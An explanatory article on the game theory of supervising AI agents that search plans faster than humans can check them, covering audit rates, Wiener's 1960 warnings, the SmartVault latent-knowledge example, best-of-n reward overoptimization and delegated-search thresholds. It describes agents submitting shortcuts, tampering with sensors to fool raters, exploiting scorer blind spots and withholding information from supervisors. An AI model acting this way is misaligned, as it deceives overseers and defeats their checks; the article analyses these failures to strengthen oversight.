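# Game theory of supervising AI systems that search plans faster than humans can check them

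## Three ways a fast planner can get ahead of its supervisor

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, placing orders or running other programs. The people who deploy an agent can usually approve its actions in advance, check some of them afterwards, or switch it off. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides, is one way to study this arrangement. Supervision gets difficult when the agent can work through possible courses of action much faster than a person can follow.

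Suppose a small shop asks a coding agent to make its checkout page load faster (all numbers in this example are invented). Overnight the agent writes 4,000 changes to the code, tries each on a private copy of the site and measures the loading time. In the morning it submits one change, sixty lines long, which an engineer has to approve before it goes live. The engineer is the supervisor, meaning the person or institution that may approve, check, stop or penalise what the agent does. The overnight work is search, which means generating and comparing many possible plans, usually by simulating their results, before proposing or carrying out one. The sixty-line change is the proposal, the one plan the agent puts forward from all those it searched.

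The agent's speed gives it three different advantages over the engineer, and removing one can leave the other two in place.

### Volume, knowledge and reaction time

A volume gap exists when one or more agents take more actions than the supervisor can check. Suppose the shop grows and runs fifty agents, each submitting twelve changes a day, while four engineers can each properly read thirty changes a day. With 600 changes and 120 checks, the audit probability, or the chance that a given action is checked, is at most 0.2. If the shop doubles the number of agents without hiring more engineers, that maximum falls to 0.1.

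The 4,000 overnight trials do not count in this calculation, because a plan that is simulated but never carried out has no outside effects, so nobody needs to check it. The agent could try four million changes and the engineer would still have sixty lines to read in the morning. Let *s* be the number of plans searched in a day, *a* the number of actions taken, and *c* the number of checks the supervisor can make. There is a volume gap when *a* is larger than *c*, whatever the value of *s*. This holds only if the simulation is sealed. If the private copy of the site sends real emails or charges real cards, every trial is an action, and all 4,000 would have gone unchecked overnight.

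Search matters much more for the knowledge gap, which can open over a single proposal. Suppose the fastest version of the page omits the discount-code box on older phones. The agent tested older phones, so its records include this result, but the engineer sees only sixty lines of code and a loading time. Game theorists call this information asymmetry, meaning that one side knows something relevant to the decision that the other does not. This can happen without the agent hiding anything. If its instructions reward only loading time, it may simply submit the fastest version. Giving the engineer the full search record would help little. It would replace the knowledge gap with a volume gap, because 4,000 results are more than she can read.

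Suppose the shop now lets the agent put changes live by itself. One change begins to corrupt customers' orders within two seconds, but the alert takes five minutes to reach the engineer. She has only this change to check and sees at once what is wrong, so she lacks neither knowledge nor capacity, but she learns of the problem after the harm has begun. Whether this reaction-time gap does lasting damage depends on the critical time, the time from the start of a harmful action to the point after which nobody can stop it. Requiring her approval before anything goes live closes the gap, but it doesn't solve the problem with the discount-code box, and at 600 proposals a day it creates a queue.

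### A game with four outcomes

In game theory, a game consists of players, their strategies, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. In the shop, the agent can submit a sound change or a shortcut, which loads fast because it drops something the shop needs. The engineer can check the proposal or approve it unread. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are again invented for illustration.

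| | Engineer checks | Engineer approves unread |
|---|---|---|
| Agent submits a sound change | agent 0, engineer −1 | agent 0, engineer 0 |
| Agent submits a shortcut | agent −4, engineer −1 | agent +1, engineer −10 |

A check lowers the engineer's payoff by 1 and, for now, is assumed to find any shortcut in the plan. A shortcut in a plan she doesn't read lowers her payoff by 10. The agent's −4 might stand for a lower score in training or a loss of permissions. It means only that the agent tends to choose options with higher payoffs, whether or not it has feelings.

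None of the four cells is an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. If the engineer always checks, the agent does best with sound changes, and she then does better not checking. If she never checks, the agent does best with shortcuts, and she then does better checking. The equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies, where each player chooses by chance with fixed probabilities. If the engineer checks with probability *p*, a shortcut brings the agent −4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 − 5*p* on average, and a sound change brings 0. The two are equal at *p* = 1/5. If the agent submits shortcuts with probability *q*, the engineer loses 1 by checking and an average of 10*q* by approving unread, so she is indifferent at *q* = 1/10. In equilibrium she checks one proposal in five, one proposal in ten is a shortcut, and she loses 1 on average. Each player's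 probability depends on the other's payoffs, because it has to leave the other indifferent.

The supervisor can do better with commitment, which means announcing a strategy first and convincing the agent that she will follow it. If she commits to checking 21% of proposals, a shortcut is worth 1 − 5 × 0.21 = −0.05 to the agent, so it submits sound changes instead. Her average loss drops from 1 to 0.21. But once every change is sound, she could save that 0.21 by not checking at all, and an agent that expects her to stop checking will go back to shortcuts. She therefore needs checks she cannot skip, such as software that selects proposals at random and blocks them until somebody has read them.

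The three gaps affect this game in different ways. When there are too many proposals, the supervisor cannot check the one in five needed to deter shortcuts. At an audit probability of 0.1, a shortcut is worth +0.5 to the agent, so it will take one every time. A knowledge gap makes each check less effective. If her check finds only half of the shortcuts, she has to check two proposals in five to get the same deterrent effect. If it finds fewer than one in five, even checking every proposal will not deter the agent.

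A supervisor who always reacts late depends far more on commitment than one who reacts in time, and she also needs a penalty that still affects the agent afterwards. Suppose her check comes after the change has gone live and done its harm. If the agent has taken a shortcut, she now loses 11 by checking, the harm plus the work, and 10 by leaving it alone. She therefore never gains by checking, so the agent takes the shortcut every time and she loses 10. But if she announces that she will check 21% of the time and penalize the shortcuts she finds, and the agent believes her, this still deters it just as it did before.

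### Wiener's article and Samuel's reply

The worry about speed goes back at least to *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published in *Science* by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener rejects the view that people can interfere with a machine whenever they like because nothing comes out of it that they did not put in. He grants that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but the machine may finish its task long before they do, so their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". This can happen even if the machine is no more intelligent than its operator, as long as it is faster. Wiener compares the operator to a driver whose car has already hit the wall by the time he reacts.

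That argument describes the reaction-time gap, and Wiener later adds one closer to the knowledge gap. He writes that the power to stop a machine is not enough if people lack the information they need to know when to use it. He compares them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. He also describes a bottle factory set to maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The factory is slow by a computer's standard, but the bottles pile up faster than the owner finds out about them. Wiener says the trouble comes from coupling two controllers with very different time scales, whichever of them is quicker.

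Wiener's checkers example is weaker. After ten to twenty hours of practice, IBM's checkers program could beat the man who had programmed it, and Wiener took this to mean that it had escaped its maker's fully effective control. The programmer could no longer predict its moves, which is a real loss, but he could still have switched it off in the middle of a game.

Wiener concludes that if an action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody has the data to intervene before it is complete, people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they want. People sometimes state this conclusion more broadly than he did. His condition fits an agent with permission to change the live site, but not one that has to wait for the engineer's approval, because the engineer can stop that agent before it acts. Of Wiener's arguments, only the one from missing information still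 applies in full to an agent that needs approval.

He also saw a weakness in plans that a machine has tested only in simulation. A machine could not learn nuclear war from real wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to train on war games, and if the games scored victory wrongly, it might win on points while sacrificing national survival. The shop's agent similarly tests its plans on a private copy of the website, so overnight it has learned things the engineer hasn't, but only about how the copy behaves.

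Wiener would also have doubted the table of payoffs. He argued that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's game theory suits games like tic-tac-toe, which have a complete theory. In checkers, finding the best move against the best reply to the best reply, and so on, is impossible, and a player has no reason to think that trying is the best policy against an opponent as limited as himself. Admiral Nelson did better by studying how his enemies had fought before. The caution is fair, because checking one proposal in five is the right rate against an agent that works out its best response to truly random checks, but an agent with a record of the engineer's past reviews might find something easier to exploit, for example that she approves everything late on a Friday.

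The article reached well beyond engineers. The historian Sungook Hong, in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004), treats it as the symbolic beginning of a new way of thinking about people and machines in that decade. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the passages collected in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insists that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out only what someone has put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He argues that the machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, either specified in advance or derived from those by the programmer's rules. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes a version in which Samuel addresses Wiener by name.

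Wiener had set out to reject this opinion, so on this point the two men were partly talking past each other. Samuel's premise counts against the more dramatic part of the article, which revives the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prophecy of machines dominating mankind, but it doesn't affect the argument about timing. The bottle factory has no will and does exactly what its owner set it to do, yet it ruins him. Search also fits Samuel's description. The engineer chose the goal of a faster page, and the agent derived sixty lines from it by rules that people wrote, but she had never seen those lines before this morning.

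Samuel did not change his mind. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, in draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and objected to blaming the computer for human failings. In the same drafts, he credited the computer with a million-fold speed advantage over the brain. So he accepted Wiener's premise about speed but thought little of what Wiener feared followed from it.

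A coding agent that searches for plans all night and then waits for approval doesn't fit neatly into this debate, because it does its fast work before anyone needs to intervene and then pauses for the supervisor. People who agree that such agents can out-plan their supervisors still disagree about which gap between agent and supervisor causes the harm, and about what the supervisor can do. The options are to judge the proposal on its merits, make random checks backed by penalties, rely on agents built to ask first, or have other AI systems do the checking.

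## The case that fast search defeats human supervision

On the pessimistic view, a supervisor who approves an agent's proposals has much less control than she seems to. She can only approve what looks good to her, so an agent that compares thousands of plans and submits the one that looks best will sooner or later submit a bad one. Some people argue this from what the supervisor cannot see, others from how little time she has.

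### A planner that searches for what looks good

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. It has too many sensors and moving parts for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates it for her. One model uses the camera's current view to predict what the camera would show after a possible sequence of actions. People rate some of these predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches over action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video should get the best rating.

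A person can follow some of these sequences, but many are far too complicated. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has left with the real one. The predicted video looks perfect, so the sequence gets a high rating and the system carries it out. This can happen without any hostility toward the owner, because the system selects videos that people will like, and they can rate a faked video as highly as a true one.

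More time would help Wiener's driver, who reacts too late, but not her, because she could study the video for a week before approving the plan and still see a diamond. The information she needs, which is the latent knowledge of the title, does exist, because the predictor must have taken the tampering into account somewhere in its calculations to work out what a tampered camera would show.

Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on installing more cameras, having some of them watch the others, and asking the raters to pay closer attention. They think these measures are sensible but may stop working once the plans are sophisticated enough, and they want methods that hold even in the worst case. They also think it dangerous to depend on adding ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. People could refuse to build such planners, but if the planners work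 very well, somebody will probably build them anyway.

They would rather ask the predictor what is going on, by training an extra part of it, called a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People would train the reporter on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays truthful on hard ones. But two different reporters would do equally well in training. One translates the predictor's information into human terms, and the other works out what a person watching the video would believe. They agree on every easy case, but on a hard case, where the video would fool the person, only the translator gives the right answer. If training produces the other one, the search goes back to favoring plans that fool people. Any mistakes in the training answers make this more likely, because a reporter that imitates people will match their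 mistakes too.

The Alignment Research Center announced the work in *ARC's first technical report*, which describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The vault example shows that this mapping can go wrong, but not how often. The researchers reject a training method as soon as they can describe one consistent case in which it fails, however unlikely. When the center later ran a prize for solutions, it said that the problem was unsolved in the worst case but that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

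### Doubts about oversight at superhuman speed

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) raise a similar doubt in *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal analysis of the European Union's AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. They write that agents that operate "at superhuman speed and scale" are difficult to oversee, including when several agents and their subagents interact.

They also doubt the usual emergency tools. A kill switch shuts the system down when a certain event occurs, so somebody has to foresee and specify that event, which is often impossible for an agent working in new situations. A rollback returns the system to an earlier safe state, but this may not be possible once the agent has done something irreversible.

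Article 14 of the Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand them, interpret their output, overrule them and stop them. Gardhouse and colleagues call this naive for agents, because it depends on a person being able to follow the agent's behavior in real time and on it being technically feasible to halt or reverse the agent's actions. They also point out that although the company that makes a system must design it for oversight, the company that uses it has no clear duty to put the oversight measures in place. Even where oversight works, having to watch an agent removes part of the reason for using one.

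These are reasons to expect difficulty, but the three authors claim only that kill switches and rollbacks "might not be effective", and they don't measure either. Their opening example also doesn't fit a worry about superhuman agents well, because the customers out-planned the agent. The AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small vending machine in its office, where Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version at the Wall Street Journal lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

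### How likely a search is to find a blind spot

The SmartVault story contains one plan that fools the owner. To estimate how likely a search is to find such a plan, let *h* be the share of possible plans that fall in a blind spot, meaning harmful plans that would pass the supervisor's check. A plan drawn at random misses the blind spot with probability 1 − *h*. If the agent draws *n* plans independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − *h*)ⁿ, so the search finds at least one blind-spot plan with probability 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

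Suppose *h* is 0.001, or one plan in a thousand. With an equally good check in each case, the chance of finding at least one blind-spot plan is about 1% for a search over 10 plans, about 63% for 1,000 plans, and 98% for the shop's coding agent, with its 4,000 overnight trials.

But an agent that finds a harmful plan that the check would miss may not submit it. Suppose half of all plans would pass the check, one in a thousand is harmful but would pass, and the agent picks at random among the passing plans it finds. The chance that its proposal is harmful is then 0.001/0.5, or 0.2%, whether it has searched ten plans or ten million. More search raises that chance only if something makes the agent favor the harmful ones.

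The agent's goal may directly favor a blind-spot plan, as when the shop's agent dropped the discount-code box for speed. An agent that maximizes the supervisor's own score, as the SmartVault does, will also favor blind-spot plans if they tend to score higher than honest ones. If the agent always prefers them, it will propose a harmful plan whenever its search finds one, and a search of 1,000 plans has a 63% chance of finding one. The agent doesn't need to know that the plan is harmful.

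The formula also assumes independent draws, which real searches seldom make. A thousand small variations on ten basic ideas are closer to ten draws than to a thousand. But an agent that keeps improving its highest-scoring plan may reach a blind spot in far fewer steps than random draws would, especially if it can predict how the supervisor will judge each version.

The same arithmetic applies when the supervisor tests her check. If she tries it on 100 random plans, she has only a 9.5% chance of finding a blind spot that covers one plan in a thousand, whereas the agent then searches 4,000 plans.

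### Why the best-scoring plan is overrated

Search can also mislead a supervisor whose check has no blind spot but is inaccurate. Suppose she scores each plan as its true value plus an error, where value and error are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The scores then have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.414. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the highest of 1,000 scores is about 1.414 × 3.24 = 4.58 on average.

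Value and error have the same distribution and count equally toward the score, so each makes up half of it on average. The best-scoring plan therefore has an expected true value of about 2.29, and its score is too high by about 2.29 on average. This excess comes entirely from picking the maximum, since her scores for ordinary plans are right on average.

The supervisor still benefits from a larger search. The winning plan has an expected true value of about 1.09 when the system searches ten plans, and more than double that when it searches 1,000. If she knows the distribution of her errors, she can halve every score and her estimates will be right on average.

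Whether search keeps helping depends on how common very large errors are. With normal errors, a plan worth 1 is about 12 times as likely as a plan worth 0 to get a score of 3, and about 245 times as likely to get a score of 6, so a higher score is stronger evidence that the plan is good. With heavy-tailed errors, huge mistakes are still rare but much more common than with normal errors. Under the Cauchy distribution, a standard example, the better plan is twice as likely to get a score of 3, 1.4 times as likely to get a 6, and only 1.02 times as likely to get a 100. The highest scores then carry almost no information about value. A large search selects the plans with those scores, so its winner is barely better than a random plan.

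A bug in the scoring program can have much the same effect. Suppose one plan in a thousand triggers a bug that gives it a score of 100 regardless of its true value, while all other plans have normal errors as before. All numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Plans searched | Chance of meeting a one-in-a-thousand plan | True value of the winner, normal errors | True value of the winner, with the bug |
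|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With the bug, more search helps up to about 150 plans and hurts after that. At 10,000 plans, the winning plan almost certainly triggers the bug, and its true value is the same as an average plan's. If the plans that trigger the bug are harmful, say worth −5 each, a search over 1,000 plans yields about −2.3 on average.

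### Experiments with best-of-n selection

AI developers often use a simple search of this kind, called best-of-n selection. A language model writes *n* answers to the same question, a reward model (a second model trained to predict how good an answer is) scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied how optimizing a stand-in for what people want can raise the predicted reward while the real reward falls. In the newest work, researchers try to establish when this happens.

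In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out how search affects the value of the chosen answer when true value has an upper limit. With normal errors, more search always helps. With Laplace errors, whose tails are somewhat fatter, the value of the chosen answer rises to a plateau. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to the value of an answer picked at random. These results assume that errors are equally large for good and bad answers. If the scores of bad answers vary more, search can end up doing worse than a random pick even when the errors are normal.

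*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. If the scores of incorrect answers vary enough, a large search tends to select an incorrect one, even if incorrect answers score lower on average. This could easily happen with a human supervisor, who will probably make her largest errors on the plans she finds hardest to follow.

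Ordinary tests can miss faults in a scoring system that a larger search would expose. Suppose two scoring systems perform alike except on the top-scoring share δ of answers. Gui and colleagues prove that the results of searching *n* answers with them differ by at most the full range of possible values times 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. This bound has the same form as the blind-spot formula. A fault that affects only the top thousandth of scores barely shows in the results until the search covers about a thousand answers. In one of their simulations, more search eventually made the results worse even though the scorer's ranking accuracy was 0.83.

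The results on real data are much milder. Gui and colleagues analyzed public collections of answers from four language models on five kinds of task. Failures were rare and occurred only in code generation, which is reassuring for most uses but less so for coding agents. The collections also held only 32 answers per question, so they provide little evidence about a search over thousands.

In a separate test with 256 answers to each math problem, the only clear failure occurred when a reward model was given the answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at 4 answers and was about six percentage points lower at 256. When the reward models were given both question and answer, no test showed a statistically supported decline.

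Overrating also occurs in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) covers models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The more candidate movements the program compares, the more it favors those whose predicted scores are too high. The researchers tried choosing at random among the high scorers instead of always taking the top one, but with 75 candidates this helped only modestly. More randomness reduces the effect of overestimates but also discards useful information in the scores. Combining several reward models also reduces the problem without eliminating it, according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which proposes a more pessimistic way of scoring.

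### Authority without information

A supervisor can still refuse any proposal, no matter how the agent found it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) examine what such a right is worth, for example when a chief executive supervises a division manager. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They call the supervisor the principal.

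In their model, the supervisor and the agent each try to find out what a number of possible projects are worth. If the supervisor succeeds, she chooses her own favorite. If only the agent succeeds, it recommends its favorite and she approves it. If neither succeeds, nothing happens and both get zero. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

Here *B* is her gain from her favorite project, *E* is the probability that she becomes informed, and *e* is the probability that the agent does. The parameter α measures how well their interests agree. It is the fraction of *B* she can expect from the agent's favorite project, which in the simplest version is the probability that both have the same favorite.

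An uninformed supervisor approves the agent's proposal because her other options are worse. The proposal gives her α*B* on average, which is more than zero, whereas refusing everything would give her zero and picking a project blindly could give her a very bad one. A supervisor with too many proposals to assess will be uninformed about most of them, so she will approve many that are not in her interest, which leaves the agent with the real authority even though she keeps the formal authority.

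Suppose *B* is 100 and *e* is 1, because the agent's search always finds its own favorite. Suppose also that the supervisor can properly assess six proposals in ten, so *E* = 0.6. With a well-aligned agent (α = 0.8) she gets 60 + 0.4 × 80 = 92, and with a poorly aligned one (α = 0.2) she gets 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. If the number of proposals grows until *E* = 0.01, her payoffs fall to 1 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.2 and 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8. Her own knowledge then contributes only one point, and nearly everything else depends on α.

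A good search also gives the supervisor less reason to investigate. Becoming informed is worth (1 − α*e*)*B* to her, the difference between choosing for herself and taking what the agent offers. With α = 0.8, this is 60 when the agent is informed half the time and only 20 when it always is, so she might stop reading even if she has plenty of time.

Aghion and Tirole also see an advantage in overload. A subordinate whose boss seldom overrules him has more reason to look for good projects, so *e* rises as *E* falls, and the boss may gain overall. This advantage hardly applies to an agent that already finds its favorite plan every time.

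The result about communication is worse for the supervisor. Suppose the agent has information that would make her own investigation easier. Sharing it makes her more likely to choose for herself instead of leaving the decision to the agent, so the agent gains only if it does better on average when she chooses. An agent that always finds its favorite plan can never do better under her choice, so it does best to withhold the information unless her favorite plan is just as good for it.

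All this would be harmless if α = 1, because the supervisor in the illustration would then get 100 whatever the value of *E*. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) apply this branch of economics to AI agents that report to people or to other AI agents. They agree that an information gap is not a problem in itself if the better-informed side has fully aligned incentives, but they do not think people can count on such alignment. They cite experiments, some in simulated settings, in which AI models deceived people or pursued goals of their own.

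Aghion and Tirole treat α as fixed, but it may change with the number of plans the agent compares. In the example with the scoring bug, the winning plan is worth 1.08 when the agent compares ten plans and nothing when it compares 10,000, although the agent's goal is the same. An engineer who comes to trust an agent when its searches are small can therefore be wrong to trust it after the shop buys more computing power.

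They also assume that an unwelcome project is no worse for the supervisor than no project, and say in a footnote that her automatic approval depends on this. Suppose instead that one proposal in five harms her by 900 and the rest benefit her by 100. Approving proposals unread is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 900 = −100 on average, so she does better by refusing everything. She can also withhold approval until the agent shows her verifiable evidence that rules out the harmful kind of plan. So a supervisor who risks serious harm does not have to approve what she cannot assess, but if she refuses everything, she gives up the agent's work.

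### Diminishing returns and repairable checks

The returns to search diminish quickly, which weakens the argument's claim about speed. In the example with normal errors, going from 1,000 plans to a million raises the winner's expected true value only from 2.29 to about 3.4, and the overrating grows by the same amount. With a blind spot covering one plan in a thousand, searching 3,000 plans already gives a 95% chance of finding a plan in it. An agent a thousand times faster is therefore hardly more dangerous, and slowing it down from a million plans to 100,000 would not help the supervisor.

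The size of the blind spot, *h*, matters much more, but the calculation holds it fixed. To keep the chance of meeting a blind-spot plan at 1%, *h* has to be about one in 100,000 for a search over 1,000 plans, and about one in ten million for a search over 100,000. If the supervisor had to find and exclude harmful plans one by one, she could never keep up with the search.

But a blind spot covers a whole kind of plan, and a single repair can close it for every plan of that kind. Once a customer complains that the discount-code box is missing on an older phone, the engineer can add an automatic test that checks for it. Any later change that drops the box on those phones will fail the test, however many such changes the agent generates. The pessimistic conclusion therefore holds only if new kinds of harmful plan keep appearing faster than people can add tests for them, and the formula gives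 no reason to expect that.

The engineer needed the complaint, but the owner of the SmartVault may never get one, because a good enough fake keeps looking like her diamond. Supervisors can learn from harm that becomes visible afterwards, provided the first case was not a disaster. The argument is strongest where harm stays hidden, because supervisors then cannot use past cases to improve the check.

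Some evidence suggests that people can get at hidden information of this kind. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes language models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, which are simple statistical readings of a model's internal activity, usually recovered the right answer even when the model's output was wrong. But the researchers could tell that the probes worked only because they had planted the errors and knew the right answers. The owner of the vault has no such answers for the plans that would fool her, so she can't tell whether a probe is picking up the truth or only what she would believe.

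## The case for judging the proposal and ignoring the search

The owner of the SmartVault needs to know what her planner knows because she can't tell a real diamond from a faked video of one. A supervisor who can tell good results from bad ones doesn't need to know what the agent knows. She can announce in advance what she will accept, let the agent search however it likes, and check only the proposal it brings her. Economists and computer scientists have shown that, under certain assumptions, she can always get at least half the value she would get by doing the whole search herself, and often nearly all of it.

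### Delegated search with a threshold

*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) contains the central model. The agent draws *n* options at random. Each is worth *x* to the supervisor and *y* to the agent, and neither value is negative. The supervisor knows *n* and the distribution of *x*, but she never sees the draws. Before the search, she announces a threshold θ. The agent proposes one option, she verifies its *x*, and she accepts it if *x* is at least θ. If she rejects it, both get zero. The agent therefore proposes the option with the highest *y* among those that meet the threshold.

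Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that a supervisor gains nothing by demanding a ranked list or a full account of the search, as long as she can only adopt something the agent found. Any longer procedure has a set of options it could end with. If she announces that set as the acceptable proposals, the agent will pick its favorite from it, which is the option it would have steered the longer procedure toward anyway.

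As an illustration, let her values be uniform between 0 and 1 and let the agent's tastes have nothing to do with them. The accepted option is then a random one from those above θ, worth (1 + θ)/2 on average, and the chance that no option clears the threshold is θⁿ. Her expected payoff is

(1 − θⁿ)(1 + θ)/2

With ten options, the best threshold is about 0.73. At least one option clears it 96% of the time, and an option that clears it is worth 0.865 on average, so she expects about 0.83. If she searched all ten herself and took the best, she would expect 10/11, or about 0.91. With 1,000 options, the best threshold is about 0.9924, and she expects 0.996.

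The agent's tastes could also be the exact reverse of hers. Bechtel and Dughmi (2020) point out in *Delegated Stochastic Probing* that such an agent always proposes the acceptable option she likes least. The table gives her expected payoff in both cases, using the best threshold for each.

| Options searched | Supervisor searches personally | Threshold, unrelated tastes | Threshold, opposed tastes | No threshold, unrelated tastes | No threshold, opposed tastes |
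|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.828 | 0.782 | 0.5 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.969 | 0.955 | 0.5 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.001 |

If the supervisor accepts every proposal, a larger search by the AI doesn't help her when their preferences are unrelated, and it hurts her when they are opposed. If she accepts only proposals that meet a standard she has set, a larger search helps her in both cases. She then does better with an AI that wants the opposite of what she wants but searches 1,000 options than she would by searching ten options herself.

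She does have to raise the threshold as the search grows. If she leaves it at 0.73, her expected value will never exceed 0.865, however fast the agent becomes. Setting it too high is worse. With a threshold of 0.9924 and an agent that has looked at only ten options, the agent will find something acceptable about 7% of the time, and her expected value is 0.07. Kleinberg and Kleinberg suggest that knowing how much the agent has searched matters more than knowing how much it gains from its proposal. The amount of search is harder to judge with AI agents than it sounds, since many of their trials may be near-copies of each other.

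### Why she keeps at least half

The general guarantee comes from an older problem about a gambler. He sees *n* random prizes one at a time and has to take or leave each on the spot. A prophet who knows all the prizes in advance takes the largest. Prophet inequalities bound how much less a gambler with a good stopping rule gets than the prophet.

The agent proposes the option it likes most among those that clear the threshold. A gambler who used the same threshold and met the options in the agent's order of preference, starting with its favorite, would stop at the same one. So if a threshold guarantees the gambler some share of the prophet's winnings in any order, it guarantees the supervisor the same share of what she would get by searching herself.

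That share is one half, by a 1984 result of the statistician Ester Samuel-Cahn. Kleinberg and Kleinberg include a proof, which is short if no single value has a positive probability. Set θ so that the best option has an even chance of exceeding it. An option's excess is the amount by which it exceeds θ, or zero if it falls short, and *S* is the sum of all the options' expected excesses.

The best option is worth at most θ plus all the excesses together, so the prophet expects at most θ + *S*. The supervisor accepts something half the time, and whatever she accepts is worth at least θ, which gives her at least θ/2. She also gets an option's full excess whenever it clears the threshold and no other option does, because the agent then has nothing else acceptable to propose. For any given option, the chance that no other clears the threshold is at least one half. Since the options are independent,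 this adds at least *S*/2. Her expected total is therefore at least (θ + *S*)/2, half of the most the prophet can expect, whatever the agent prefers.

The exact guarantees depend on what else is true:

- In general, some threshold gives her at least 1/2 of what she would expect from searching personally.
- If her values and the agent's are independent, and no single value has a positive probability, she can get at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%.
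- If she can also see how much the agent gains from its proposal, she can get at least (1 − 6/*n*) × 0.745. This beats 63% once the agent searches about 40 options. Her threshold now depends on the agent's gain, and she demands more from proposals that the agent likes better.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that none of the constants can be improved. For the first constant, suppose (again with invented numbers) that an ordinary option is worth 1 to the principal and that one option in 100,000 is worth 100, but the agent prefers ordinary ones. A search over 1,000 options finds a valuable one about 1% of the time, so the principal gets about 2 on average if she searches herself. If she accepts any proposal, the agent proposes an ordinary option and she gets 1. If she accepts only valuable options, she gets 100 about 1% of the time, which also averages about 1.

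But this bad case depends on a particular amount of search. If the agent searches a million options, it will almost certainly find a valuable one, and she can get nearly 100 by accepting nothing else. The guarantee is also pessimistic in ordinary cases. In the uniform example with ten options, the proof's threshold of 0.933 would give her only 0.48.

### Rejecting some good proposals

Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, explain why a supervisor shouldn't accept every project that is better than nothing. In their model, she can verify the chosen project but doesn't know which others were available. Their original example, in a working paper (Armstrong and Vickers 2008), is a regulator who decides whether to approve mergers.

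Suppose one merger would add 10 to the firms' profits and cost consumers 2, while another would add 4 to profits and benefit consumers by 6 (invented figures). The regulator wants the largest total. If he permits every merger that raises the total, the firms choose the first, for a total of 8. If he permits only mergers that don't hurt consumers, they choose the second, for a total of 10. But if the first merger is the only one possible, the stricter rule blocks it and the gain of 8 is lost.

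The more projects the agent is likely to have, the smaller this risk becomes and the stricter the best rule. In one of Armstrong and Vickers's examples, the supervisor cares only about her own payoff, which is uniform between −1 and 1. The agent's payoff *u* is uniform between 0 and 1, and the number of projects is random with average μ. She should then require a payoff of at least

*r*(*u*) = μ*u*/(4 + μ*u*)

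For the project the agent likes best (*u* = 1), this is 0.33 when it has two projects on average, 0.71 when it has ten, and 0.996 when it has 1,000. With very many projects, the agent has essentially no discretion, since only projects close to her maximum are acceptable.

All of this works only if the supervisor commits to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.73 and the agent brings a proposal worth 0.70, she would rather accept it than get nothing. An agent that expects her to give in can ignore the threshold and propose its own favorite, and in the uniform example her payoff drops back to 0.5. As with random checks, she can have software enforce the rule.

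### Search that costs something

Searching can use up computing power or money. Kleinberg and Kleinberg also consider a list of known options, where the agent must spend *c* to find out whether an option is feasible, which it is with probability *p*. The supervisor counts that spending as a loss to herself. She scores each option as its value *x* minus *c*/*p*, the average amount spent per success at those odds, and accepts only feasible options whose score clears a threshold. An option worth 10 that takes 2 to investigate and has a 50% chance of being feasible scores 6. With the right threshold, she gets at least half the net value of the best search she could run herself.

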